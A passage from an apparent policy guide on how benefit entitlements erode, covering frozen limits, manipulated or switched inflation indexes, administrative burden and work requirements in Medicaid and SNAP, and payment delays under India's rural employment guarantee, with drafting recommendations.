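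SSI payments, by contrast, rise with prices. When they began in January 1974, the maximum for one person was $140 a month, so a recipient could save nearly eleven months' worth before reaching the limit. In 2026 the maximum is $994 a month, and two months' worth almost reaches the limit. AARP describes Peggy Mather, a 58-year-old in Ohio who has her bank send her balance every day. When it comes close to $2,000, she spends money she does not need to spend. If she goes over, she could lose her health insurance along with the payment.

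More than two-thirds of SSI recipients have no savings at all, some of them because the rules penalize saving. The limit also affects people who are missing from that figure because their modest savings disqualify them. A bipartisan bill would raise the limits to $10,000 for a single person and $20,000 for a couple, and index them from then on. Justice in Aging, a legal advocacy group, lists a second bill, the SSI Restoration Act of 2026, that would do the same as part of a wider reform. Even $10,000 would be less than the original limit for a single person, adjusted for inflation.

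Occasionally a frozen figure makes a rule more generous. To draw on TANF's emergency fund, a state must spend more of its own money than it did in 1994, and the law does not adjust the 1994 amount for inflation. The Administration for Children and Families' *TANF Contingency Fund Issue Brief January 2026* (2026) finds that inflation has removed over half of the test's real value, so states can pass it more easily. New York has received over 40 percent of the money the fund has paid out. Someone checking a draft should find every sum of money in it, including income limits, asset limits, fees and fines, and work out who gains if it stays the same for thirty years.

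### Formulas that governments got around

An entitlement can be eroded even if its text includes an index, because someone still has to choose the index, compute it and pay the resulting amount. Argentina, Britain and Alaska each had a formula, and all three gave the people it protected less than they had expected.

Argentina published a false consumer price index after the government took control of the figures at the national statistics office in early 2007 and removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of them. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo compared the official index with prices that supermarkets posted online. The online prices implied inflation of more than 20 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, nearly three times the official rate. The same method gave results close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so a fault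 in the method probably doesn't explain the gap in Argentina. The International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina over its data in 2013, and a new government suspended the index after taking office in December 2015.

The loss from a false index compounds. If prices rise by 20 percent a year and the index records 8 percent, a payment linked to the index keeps 1.08 ÷ 1.20, or 90 percent, of its value each year. After five years it is worth 59 percent of its original value. In Argentina, much of this loss fell on people who owned government bonds linked to the index. The false index did not directly affect pensions, because from 2009 they followed a formula based on wages and tax revenue.

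Some investors eventually won compensation over Argentine statistics, though their case concerned economic growth, not prices. They held securities that paid out in years when growth passed a threshold. In 2014 Argentina moved its growth figures to a new base year, and on the new figures growth in 2013 was too low to trigger a payment. In 2023 the High Court in London ruled that the contract obliged Argentina to adjust for the change of base and ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. Argentina lost its appeal the following year. Few people who depend on a benefit have any of the advantages these investors had: a contract that set out the calculation in detail, a court outside the government's control, and enough money for years of litigation.

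Until 2011, Britain generally raised price-linked benefits and the pensions of former public employees in line with the Retail Prices Index (RPI). In June 2010 the government announced that it would switch to the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which is also a genuine measure of inflation but usually rises more slowly. For the first increase under the new rule, in April 2011, the CPI figure was 3.1 percent and the RPI figure was 4.6 percent. The Treasury expected the switch to save about £1.2 billion in the first year and nearly £6 billion a year by 2014–15. If the gap averages one percentage point, a pension linked to the CPI will be about 22 percent lower after twenty-five years than one linked to the RPI.

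The government did not need to repeal anything to do this, because the law required ministers to review benefits against the general level of prices but let them estimate that level however they thought fit. Trade unions and associations of public employees challenged the decision and lost in the High Court in 2011 and in the Court of Appeal in 2012.

Members of private pension schemes fared differently depending on a few words in their scheme's rules, often written decades earlier, and the difference amounted to many millions of pounds. The rules of one scheme, at the defence company QinetiQ, referred to the RPI "or any other suitable cost-of-living index selected by the Trustees", and in 2012 a judge held that the trustees could choose the CPI. The rules at the charity Barnardo's referred to the RPI "or any replacement adopted by the Trustees". In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this allowed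 a change only if the official statisticians had themselves replaced the RPI, which they had not done.

The government did have a reasonable argument for switching. Part of the gap between the two indexes comes from a formula in the RPI that tends to overstate price rises, and the RPI lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013. Some of what pensioners lost was therefore overpayment caused by the old index. But the CPI also left out most of the costs of owning a home, and the people who lost money had planned their retirement around the old rule. In 2030, statisticians plan to align the RPI's method with a version of the CPI that includes housing costs. Pensioners whose scheme rules kept them on the RPI will then get the lower increases too.

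Alaska stopped paying the full dividend prescribed by its formula without changing the formula. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. State law bases the total on the fund's average income over five years. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

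Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the formula did not itself authorise any spending. The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside in advance for a particular purpose, so the dividend has to compete with schools and other programmes for money in each year's budget. The formula is still in the statute book, but legislators have bargained over the amount every year since the ruling. In 2025 they paid $1,000, roughly a quarter of the amount due under the formula. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices had more than tripled in between.

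Whether Alaskans have been wronged is debatable, because the state has no income tax and paying the full dividend under the formula would have meant deeper cuts to public services, new taxes or larger withdrawals from the fund. For a drafter, the more important point is that the formula was precise enough for anyone to calculate the dividend but gave residents no legal right to receive it.

### The case against automatic increases

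An automatic increase commits a government to spending whose size it does not know. If a war doubles the price of imported fuel, the country becomes poorer, but a price-linked benefit rises so that its recipients can buy as much as before. Workers and taxpayers then bear the whole loss. When most of the budget adjusts by formula, legislators also have less money for needs that no formula covers, such as a new disease or a flood.

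Mistakes in a formula also become automatic. In 1972 the US Congress linked Social Security pensions to prices, but the rule it wrote gave future retirees credit for inflation twice. Inflation raised both the percentages in the benefit formula and the wages to which those percentages applied. In the rapid inflation of the mid-1970s, the cost of future pensions grew far beyond what Congress had intended, and Congress corrected the formula in 1977. People who retired under the new rule received less than slightly older people with similar careers, and many of them protested for years.

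The index may also be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin reported to the US Senate that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. The index was calculated as if people kept buying the same things when relative prices changed, but they switch from beef to chicken when beef gets more expensive. It was also slow to reflect new products, better quality and cheaper shops. With an overstatement of that size, a benefit meant to hold its value would grow by 24 percent in real terms over twenty years. The commission estimated that the error would add $691 billion to the national debt by 2006.

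American statisticians have since corrected part of the problem, and the commission's estimates for quality were partly guesswork. An average index can also understate a particular group's inflation. Older Americans spend more of their income on medical care, and an experimental index based on their spending has generally risen a little faster than the standard one. Boskin's findings are a better reason to let statisticians improve an index than to leave the benefit without one, since a fixed sum keeps its purchasing power only if inflation is zero.

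Some people object that indexation can leave recipients worse off. A large, well-organised group may do better by asking for more every year, and an index can hold its benefit at a level that was too low from the start. In the three years before Congress adopted automatic increases, it had raised Social Security pensions by 15, 10 and 20 percent, far faster than prices. Some conservatives favoured the automatic rule because they expected it to restrain such election-year generosity. But recipients of cash aid to poor families have never had pensioners' political strength, and when their payments depended on yearly decisions, thirteen states cut them or never raised them.

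In Iran automatic increases would have raised a harder problem, because the transfer was underfunded from the start. It cost 6.1 percent of national income in its first year, and Karshenas and Tabatabai report that the office in charge ran a deficit of 25 percent, which it covered by borrowing from the central bank. Such borrowing can push up prices. If the government had raised the transfer with prices and paid for the increases in the same way, it might have caused some of the inflation it was compensating for. The energy prices that financed the transfer were also fixed in rials, and inflation was pushing them back towards their old real level, so they would have had to be indexed too.

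These arguments justify limits on indexation more than they justify fixed sums. A text can cap the increase in any one year, for example at 5 percent, and carry the rest forward to later years. That spreads the cost of a sudden jump in prices without making recipients bear it permanently. The text can also require a review every five or ten years so that legislators can correct a formula that has gone wrong, with the increases continuing if the review never takes place.

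### Drafting the rule

An index should come from a body that does not pay the benefit and whose head the paying government cannot easily dismiss. Argentina's statistics office was part of the government that owed money on the bonds. The text can require the body to publish its method and data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. It can also name a second measure as a check. If the two differ by more than, say, two percentage points for a year, an independent panel would have to find out why. Cavallo's comparison shows that such a check can work even when officials do not cooperate. A check would not have prevented the British switch, because neither index was manipulated, so the text also has to name the index and deny ministers the power to choose another.

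Statisticians will still need to change their methods, and may one day stop publishing the index. The Barnardo's wording handles this fairly well, because it allows a replacement only when the official producer has made one. A drafter can add that the new series starts at the level the old one had reached, so that no payment falls on the day of the change. If the producer names no successor, the text should specify who chooses one and by what test, such as which published index best matches what recipients buy.

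The arithmetic of the clause matters too. Many laws raise last year's payment by last year's inflation. If a government suspends one increase of 3 percent, every later payment starts from the lower figure, and over twenty years the recipient loses more than half of one year's income from the benefit. A safer clause returns to the original amount each time:

Payment = base amount × index now ÷ index at the base date

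This formula restores a suspended increase in full the next time the allocator applies the rule, unless legislators openly change the base. The recipient still loses the money from the year of the suspension, unless the text makes it payable as a debt.

How often the payment should rise depends on inflation. At 2 percent a year, an annual increase leaves the payment at most 2 percent short. At 40 percent, the payment falls to 71 percent of its proper value just before each annual increase, and the recipient loses about 15 percent over the year. A clause can cover both situations by requiring an increase every January and also whenever prices have risen by 5 percent since the last one. A small lag will remain because official figures come out some weeks after the month they describe.

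The text also has to authorise the spending. If payment depends on an annual vote, as in Alaska, recipients can argue for the amount the formula sets, but even a perfect formula doesn't guarantee they will get it. A standing appropriation lets the allocator pay every year without a new vote, so legislators who want to pay less have to pass a law to do it. In a place like Alaska, where the constitution prevents this, the drafter would first need to amend the constitution.

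A standing appropriation can still run out if it draws on a limited fund. American Social Security pensions do not need an annual vote, but the law allows payment only from the programme's trust funds. AARP reports that the funds' trustees forecast a shortfall in 2034 and a 17 percent cut if the funds run out. Price indexation would still raise the official amount of each pension after that, but pensioners would receive only about five-sixths of it. Drafters who want the full amount paid have to specify where the money will come from when the fund is empty, for instance by requiring general taxation to cover the shortfall.

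## Making the benefit easy to claim and keep

A fully indexed and funded benefit is worth nothing to an eligible person who never receives it. In the $1,000 benefit example, falling take-up caused the largest loss after inflation. An allocator can lower take-up by making a benefit harder to learn about, claim or keep. Researchers call these difficulties administrative burden.

### One claim from application to appeal

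*Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) divides these costs into learning, compliance and psychological costs. A hotel cleaner who qualifies for public health insurance after her employer cuts her hours would face all three. She would first have to learn that the programme exists, that people with jobs can get it, and where to apply. These learning costs can stop people from ever applying. About a quarter of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage supplement for low earners, do not receive it, partly because many have never heard of it.

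To apply, the cleaner needs payslips, a lease and proof of identity. Collecting papers, travelling to an office and paying for help are compliance costs. These can be high even for the tax credit, which requires only an ordinary tax return. About 57 percent of its claimants used a tax preparer, and in 2013 preparers received an estimated $2.75 billion, or about 5 percent of the money paid out.

At an interview, an official asks the cleaner about her spending and the people she lives with. Such questions can impose psychological costs, which include stigma, stress and loss of control. Herd and Moynihan cite a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not get them. In it, 27 percent said they would not apply, and nearly half of that group gave reasons related to stigma, such as not wanting others to know they were poor.

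A year later the programme asks the cleaner to prove everything again. The letter goes to her old address, she misses the deadline, and her insurance ends. She can appeal, but while uninsured she has to learn a new procedure, find the papers again and argue with officials whose goodwill she may need later.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose there are five steps: hearing about the benefit, applying, sending proof, attending an interview and renewing for the first time. If 95 percent of the eligible people who reach each step get through it, 77 percent (0.95⁵) still have the benefit at the end, though an inspector who looked at any one step would find little wrong with it. If 90 percent got through each step, the final share would be only 59 percent.

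Each renewal adds to the loss of eligible recipients. If 5 percent of them drop out at each renewal and none return, 86 percent remain after three years of yearly renewals, but only 74 percent remain if renewals are twice yearly. An allocator can therefore reduce the number of recipients by requiring renewals more often, without changing the questions it asks.

In the United States, roughly 30 to 80 percent of eligible people receive benefits targeted at particular groups, compared with almost 100 percent for Social Security, according to Health Affairs (2020). The government already holds the earnings records that determine a Social Security pension, so a retired worker has little to prove. Paperwork does not explain the whole gap, because pensions are also larger than most targeted benefits and carry less stigma.

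### The case for friction

A government that pays a benefit only to poor people needs a way to find out who is poor. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued that hassle can be useful even if officials learn nothing from the forms. They called a requirement that does nothing but burden claimants an "ordeal". Suppose a payment would give one eligible person 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. A queue that takes 11 units from anyone who joins it keeps the second person away, while the first still gains 89.

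The government can then spend the money it saves on the person who needs it more. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a limit on what recipients may earn. A tighter limit gives a high earner less reason to cut back on work and pose as poor, so the government can offer a bigger payment without attracting impostors. In their numerical example, the payment rises from 1.25 to 1.575, and the poorer person ends up better off despite the restriction. A work requirement could have the same effect, because it burdens someone with an undeclared job much more than someone with no better use of the time. The argument is strongest where officials cannot observe need directly, as with pain or hidden income.

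People apply for a benefit if they think it is worth more to them than the hassle of claiming it. An ordeal, such as a difficult form, therefore selects the right people only if applying is still worthwhile for needier people and not for others. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that a restriction must burden impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units to a sick person with little schooling and 10 to a healthy graduate. If the hassle of the form is equivalent to losing 101 units for the sick person and 5 for the graduate, only the graduate will apply. Herd and Moynihan (2025) warn in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* that people with the greatest needs may struggle most with such demands. Ordeals also work only if applicants know roughly what the benefit is worth. Even then, the needy gain only if the savings are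 returned to them, and an allocator trying to spend less has no reason to do that.

Even a perfectly selective ordeal is a problem for an entitlement, because the law guaranteed the benefit to everyone who met the conditions, including the person who would have gained 10 units. Keeping that person away is a soft revocation, even if the result is sensible. Legislators who think such people do not need the money can exclude them openly.

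### Who gives up

The Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices between 2000 and 2014. These offices helped people apply for disability benefits but did not make the medical decisions. *Who Is Screened Out* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared 1,110 postal areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. The agency did not randomly choose which offices to close, but the timing of the closures was close to random, and applications in both groups had followed the same trend before the closures.

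After a closure, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. Awards fell by more than applications because the hassle deterred about 34 people who would have been approved for every 10 who would have been refused. Applications fell by only about 3 percent among people with the most severe conditions, but by 34 percent among those whom the agency would have refused at first and approved on appeal. They fell by 14 percent among people who had not finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates.

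The extra hassle was modest. Driving to the nearest open office took about 10 minutes longer, people who walked in waited about 5 minutes longer, and offices took 3.4 days longer to process an application. Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for 54 percent of the fall in applications and driving distance for only 4 percent. The rest came from other difficulties of switching offices. Using the government's own standard of who is disabled enough to deserve help, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve help, the closures did more good than harm.

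With food assistance, by contrast, letters and offers of help raised enrolment. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied 31,888 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) but did not receive it. They sent a randomly chosen third a letter saying that they probably qualified, and another third a similar letter that also offered help by phone. Within nine months, 6 percent of the remaining third, who were sent nothing, had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those sent only the letter and 18 percent of those offered help. Each additional enrolment cost about $20 with the letter alone and $60 with help.

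The people who enrolled because of the letters were healthier than those who enrolled unprompted, and their higher incomes entitled them to smaller benefits. Average monthly benefits were $146 among enrollees in the group left alone, $115 in the letter group and $101 in the group offered help. Here the ordinary hassle had mostly kept out people with less to gain, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. Deshpande and Li cite a similar result from an Indonesian experiment, in which making households apply in person screened out more of the richer ones.

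But the averages imply that people who enrolled only because of the offer of help received roughly $80 a month. Few people on low incomes would knowingly give up nearly $1,000 a year to avoid a phone call and some paperwork. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo conclude that people underestimated what they would gain, and that needier people underestimated it more. The 70 percent who did not call after getting a letter looked needier than those who did. So the experiment shows who responds to a letter, and visiting people who never open their post might have reached a poorer group.

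The two studies probably reached different results because they examined different kinds of hassle and benefit. SNAP pays less as income rises, so better-off people have less reason to apply. A disability claim requires medical records and detailed forms, and Deshpande and Li show that the theory of ordeals gives the opposite result when the ordeal is mental effort that is harder for less able people. A drafter cannot assume that friction will screen out the right people, and testing it on a sample of claimants first would take little effort compared with the harm of getting it wrong.

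### Arkansas and the 80-hour rule

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to implement a work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The requirement applied to adults aged 30 to 49 who had gained insurance when the state expanded the programme. Unless exempt, they had to report 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. Anyone who failed to do so in three months of a calendar year lost coverage for the rest of that year.

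Arkansas removed 18,000 people from Medicaid before a federal judge stopped its work requirement in spring 2019. Most of them had never submitted a report. In *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states and found that more than 95 percent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt. In August 2018, however, the state counted 27 percent as failing, 71 percent as exempt and only 2 percent as having reported enough activity. If fewer than 5 percent fell short, at least four in five of those counted as failing had met the requirement or should have been exempt, but had not proved it. The survey's response rate was 15 percent and its sample did not exactly match the state's list, but these flaws are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

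Many people did not know about the reporting requirement. Among adults of the affected ages with Medicaid or similar coverage, 33 percent had heard nothing about the policy, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. Nearly half of the target group did not know whether the policy applied to them.

Sommers and colleagues estimate that the requirement raised the uninsured rate in the target group by 7.1 percentage points in 2018, and that most of the coverage losses had reversed by late 2019. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025) uses national survey data and finds a smaller rise of 4.4 points. Neither study found a significant change in employment, though the later one estimated a decrease of 0.7 points. State and federal officials replied that the policy needed more time, which is reasonable because the rule lasted only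 nine months. But if more than 95 percent of people already complied or qualified for an exemption, the rule could have moved fewer than 5 percent into work.

### From mass renewals to a national work requirement

Ordinary renewals can remove far more people than one state's work requirement did. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people on Medicaid, and from April 2023 states checked everyone's eligibility again. By September 2024 they had removed more than 25 million people. KFF, a health policy research organisation, calculated that 69 percent of them had lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, without a finding that they no longer qualified. Fewer than that were removed wrongly, because some people hadn't replied since they had found other insurance or knew they earned too much. But the states could not tell those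 people from the ones who never received the letter.

In 2025 Congress imposed a work requirement in most of the country on some adults aged 19 to 64 in the expanded part of Medicaid, which covered nearly 20 million people that year. According to Paluzzi's *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (2026), they must show that they spend 80 hours a month in work, community service or a work programme, study half-time, or have an income of at least $580 a month. Pregnant women, parents of children aged 13 or younger, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt. The $580 is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which Congress has not raised since 2009. As with TANF's emergency fund, the frozen sum makes the test easier to pass, because someone paid $15 an hour earns $580 in 39 hours.

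States have to start applying the Medicaid work requirement by January 1, 2027, and some began earlier. Recipients will first face it at their next renewal, and will then have to renew twice a year instead of once. In November 2026, after several states warned that they would not be ready, the federal government offered a grace period. Until June 30, 2027, a state that accepts it can test its systems without cutting off people who fail the requirement, according to Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. States have until December 11 to decide. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that about a dozen had said they would use the extra time, while Iowa planned to start on December 1 without it. States are buying computer systems and hiring staff, though some still depend on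 decades-old software. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official estimates for Congress, expected the requirement to reduce federal spending by about $326 billion over ten years and to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034. The rule does not cut what Medicaid pays for any treatment, so nearly all of the saving has to come from covering fewer people. Congress voted openly for a formal revocation for people who neither work nor qualify for an exemption, but the rule is also a soft revocation for people who work 80 hours and cannot prove it.

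Supporters think the rule will save taxpayers money by keeping people from getting benefits they do not deserve. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours a smaller government role in health care, also argues that work is associated with better health, while the link between insurance and health is "tenuous at best". Work does correlate with better health, but healthy people find it easier to hold a job, and in Arkansas the requirement did not measurably raise employment. The evidence that insurance improves health is stronger than Paragon suggests. When the US tax authority wrote to a random selection of households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured, more of them got coverage and fewer of their middle-aged members died over the next two years. Supporters have a better case on the rule's design, because states have had longer to prepare than Arkansas did and can use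 payroll records to check whether people meet the $580 test.

The same 2025 law extended SNAP's work requirement to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents of children aged 14 to 17, and the early results are a warning. ABC News reports that participation fell by 14 percent, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than official forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulty applying the new rules. Some of the people who left no longer met the conditions, so the fall reflects both openly enacted cuts and paperwork losses, in unknown proportions.

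### Drafting a benefit that people keep

Under automatic enrolment, the payer finds eligible people in government records and starts paying them without an application unless they decline. This suits a pension or a child benefit, because governments record births and earnings, but not a disability benefit, because officials rarely know about a disability until someone applies. A reluctant payer can call a scheme automatic while still posting out forms for people to sign, or let its data agreement with the tax office lapse so that it finds fewer people. The text should therefore define enrolment as a first payment that requires no action from the recipient, list the records the payer must search, and keep an ordinary application open for anyone the records miss. Out-of-date records will cause some payments to people who no longer qualify, and these will continue until the payer corrects its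 list.

A second clause can require payments to continue until the payer shows that the recipient no longer qualifies. Suppose 1,000 people receive $500 a month and 30 of them have stopped qualifying. If the payer needs six months to find this out from its own records, it pays out $90,000 in error. If it instead stops paying everyone who fails to return a form, and 5 percent of the 970 people who still qualify lose six months of payments as a result, they lose about $145,000. In this example, the wrongly withheld payments exceed the overpayments whenever more than about 3 percent of the people who still qualify are cut off.

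The payer can get around such a clause by treating silence as proof of ineligibility, by reviewing people every month, or by continuing to pay and demanding the money back later. Drafters can address these tactics by specifying that failure to return a letter does not prove ineligibility, that reviews happen at most once a year unless the payer has specific evidence of a change, and that recipients repay only what they obtained by knowingly giving false information. The last rule is expensive because the payer has to cover the cost of honest mistakes, including large ones.

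Putting the burden of proof on the payer has little effect if the payer can stop the benefit first and wait for an appeal. People who cannot manage a form often cannot manage an appeal either, as the closures of disability offices suggest. The payer should have to make its case to an independent decision-maker before it stops paying. It should also face a time limit, so that it cannot leave new claimants waiting instead. The payer will still find it hard to prove that someone has no disability or has hidden income. It could therefore be required to prove only what official records can show, while claimants declare the rest under penalty for lying. The payer can then investigate a random sample of claims. Some false claims will still be paid, but the payer can use the sample to estimate how much they cost.

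A published take-up target gives the payer a reason to look for eligible people it has missed. Herd and Moynihan note that American states must report benefits paid to people who do not qualify, but need not report systematically on eligible people who get nothing. In 2020 SNAP's overpayment rate was 5 to 6 percent, while about 20 percent of eligible people received no benefit. A payer can meet a target on paper by defining eligibility narrowly, counting people who have claimed but receive no money, or signing up the easiest cases. An independent body should therefore estimate take-up from household surveys and publish it by region and household type.

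A target also needs a consequence for missing it, or the payer can ignore it. The text could suspend all terminations for missing paperwork whenever take-up is below, say, 90 percent. That would give the payer a reason to simplify its forms, but also a reason to approve doubtful claims. The same independent body should therefore check a random sample of payments and publish the overpayment rate beside the take-up rate, so that a payer cannot improve one by worsening the other unnoticed.

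## Paying on time: deadlines, queues and penalties for delay

A claimant who gets through every form and interview may still wait months for the money, and the allocator gains from the wait even if it eventually pays in full. Suppose a government owes recipients $100 million a month and starts paying two months late. In the first year it spends $1 billion instead of $1.2 billion. After that it pays twelve months' worth every year, but it always holds $200 million that it owes recipients. If it would otherwise borrow that amount at 7 percent, it saves $14 million a year in interest. A minister who has overspent may care more about the first-year saving, because it moves a cost into the next budget.

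Some claimants never collect. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that about 110,000 Americans had died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal. Many might have lost their appeals, and relatives can sometimes collect what was due, but the government keeps the rest. Other people give up or buy what they need elsewhere. If a patient pays for a private operation after a year on a public waiting list, the public hospital avoids the cost without refusing treatment.

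### Waiting in place of a price

If a service is free and there is not enough of it, something other than price has to limit demand. Cotton Lindsay and Bernard Feigenbaum explained how a waiting list does this in *Rationing by Waiting Lists* (1984), which applied the theory to British hospitals. Standing in a queue uses up time, like the ordeals that Nichols and Zeckhauser studied. Being on a list does not, so the wait deters people only because treatment is worth less to them when it comes later. In the meantime they may recover, get worse or find another remedy. A person joins the list if

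v × e^(−gt) > c

where v is what immediate treatment would be worth, g is the rate at which that value falls, t is the expected wait and c is the cost of getting on the list, such as appointments and tests.

Suppose two patients would each value immediate treatment at £1,000, and joining the waiting list costs each of them £300. For the first patient, the treatment loses about 5 percent of its value with each month of delay, so joining is worthwhile if the wait is under 24 months. For the second, it loses about 20 percent a month, and the limit is six months. A one-year wait therefore deters the patient who loses more from delay. Hospitals reduce this problem by treating urgent cases first. The theory also implies that extra operations will shorten a list by less than planners expect, because a shorter wait attracts people who had not thought the list worth joining.

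With cash benefits, the wait costs most to people who have no savings and must borrow.

### India's fifteen-day rule

The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA) of 2005 gave every rural household in India a right to 100 days of paid manual work a year. If the state did not provide work within 15 days of an application, it owed an unemployment allowance. Wages were due within a fortnight of the work.

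At first, workers who were paid late had to prove the delay and claim compensation under an older wage law. The Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that 249 workers had received a total of 498,000 rupees, or 2,000 each. In January 2014 the government introduced a much smaller payment that workers did not have to claim. They were to receive 0.05 percent of their unpaid wages for each day of delay beyond the sixteenth day after the muster roll, or attendance register, closed. That rate comes from the full text of the rule, as quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Swaraj Abhiyan (VI) versus Union of India & Ors* (2018), though some press reports give it as 0.5 percent.

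A worker whose wages of 3,000 rupees are 30 days late is owed 3,000 × 0.0005 × 30 = 45 rupees in compensation, a simple rate of about 18 percent a year. The Indian government can borrow at about 7 percent, so it should lose money by holding back wages. The worker may lose money too, since borrowing the 3,000 rupees from a moneylender at 3 percent a month would cost 90 rupees in interest.

The penalty failed mainly because the software stopped counting days too early. When a spell of work ends, local officials record attendance, measure the work and prepare an electronic payment order, which two of them sign. The state government is responsible up to that point. The central government then sends the money to the workers' banks. The 2014 rule required the software to count the days until wages reached the worker's account. In practice it stopped at the second signature, so it did not count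 the central government's delay.

Narayanan, Dhorajiwala and Golani, in *MGNREGA payout delays underestimated*, analysed more than nine million payment records from 2016–17, drawn from 3,446 village councils in ten states. Only 21 percent of payments arrived within 15 days. In another 32 percent of the records, local officials signed the payment order in time but the money came late, and the software registered no delay. In the remaining 47 percent, the software counted only part of the delay. In one worked example, a worker is owed 1,002 rupees and the register closes on July 5. Officials sign the order on September 10, and the money arrives on October 20. The software would count 52 late days and 26 rupees of compensation, instead of the correct 92 days and 46 rupees. Over the whole sample, it recorded 156 million of the 360 million rupees due in compensation.

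Workers did not receive most of the recorded compensation either. A local official had to approve it and could reject it on arbitrary grounds, and that year the government paid only 6 percent of the recorded amount. If the same share applied to the sample, workers received about 2.6 percent of what they were legally owed (0.43 × 0.06), and the effective penalty was about half a percent a year instead of 18 percent. The central government faced no penalty for its part of the delay.

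A follow-up in Business Standard found that 32 percent of payments arrived on time in the first half of 2017–18, while the government claimed 85 percent. The government's figure was probably accurate for what it measured, because states were by then signing about 85 percent of payment orders on time.

### The government's defence and the court's answer

The ministry told the Supreme Court that the compensation was meant only for inefficiency by state officials. The rule gave some support for this, because the stages it required states to time ended when officials uploaded the payment order. The ministry also blamed states for sending incomplete papers, since financial rules did not allow it to release funds without complete ones. The finance ministry had been franker in a note of August 2017, which gave the availability of funds as one cause of the delays.

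In May 2018 the court rejected this defence. It held that the reason for a delay was "not at all the concern of the worker" and that neither level of government could pass the burden to the other. It ordered the ministry to draw up an urgent programme for paying both wages and compensation, but then closed the case.

Three years later the central government still took 26 days on average to transfer wages in Andhra Pradesh, according to LibTech's *The Central Government is taking 26 days on Average to Complete Wage* (2021). *MGNREGA as a Technological Laboratory* (Bheemarasetti, De and colleagues, 2025) examined 31.36 million transactions from 2021–22 in ten states. The states had become much faster, completing their stage within 15 days for 94 percent of payments, but the central government met its own seven-day limit for fewer than 40 percent.

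It owed 399 million rupees in compensation for delays in the sample but neither recorded nor paid it. That is 0.87 percent of the wages, equivalent to 17 chargeable days of delay on every rupee. Bheemarasetti and colleagues estimate about 4 billion rupees for all transactions in the ten states. Scaling up by the number of transactions alone gives about 3.5 billion, so the total is less certain than the sample figure.

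The timing of the delays suggests a shortage of money. Payments were usually prompt in the first quarter of the financial year, then slowed when funds ran low around September and again in February and March. Faulty software would have caused delays all year round. In 2017–18 the same system took an average of one day to pay workers in Madhya Pradesh and 51 days in West Bengal. About a fifth of each year's budget went on clearing debts from earlier years, which is consistent with late payment moving costs from one budget to the next.

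In 2021 the ministry also began paying workers through separate channels according to caste, which it said would improve accounting. People who had worked side by side were paid at different times, sometimes more than a month apart. The central government paid 47 percent of workers from the Scheduled Castes within seven days, compared with 33 percent of those outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. There were reports of tension at worksites. The ministry withdrew the order that November, but the separate channels stayed in use until the end of the financial year.

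Narayanan and colleagues thought that late wages were driving workers away from the programme, but *Payment delay in workfare programmes and household welfare* finds more participation where delays are longer. Its explanation is that families who borrow while they wait for wages have to work more to repay the loan. Both effects are plausible, since people with another job to go to can leave, while people in debt often cannot. Rising participation is therefore weak evidence that a work guarantee is working well.

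### The law that replaced it

Parliament replaced MGNREGA in December 2025, and the new law took effect on July 1, 2026. The government argues in *Reforming MGNREGA for Viksit Bharat* (PIB, 2025) that higher incomes, better connections and more varied livelihoods have changed what rural workers need. The new law, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (India Code, 2025), raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days. It also requires states to suspend the work for a total of 60 days a year during sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find labour.

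The more important change is in who pays. The central government used to pay the whole wage bill, as The News Minute explains, but most states now pay 40 percent. The central government also sets an allocation for each state, and a state that spends more has to cover the whole excess. Households can still demand work, but the central government's contribution no longer rises with their demand.

This changes what a state gains by refusing. The unemployment allowance must be at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days of the year and half after that, and states have to pay all of it under both laws. At a wage of 300 rupees, a day costs most states the following, leaving out materials and administration:

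| | Providing work | Refusing, first 30 days | Refusing, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old law | 0 | 75 | 150 |
| New law, within the allocation | 120 | 75 | 150 |
| New law, above the allocation | 300 | 75 | 150 |

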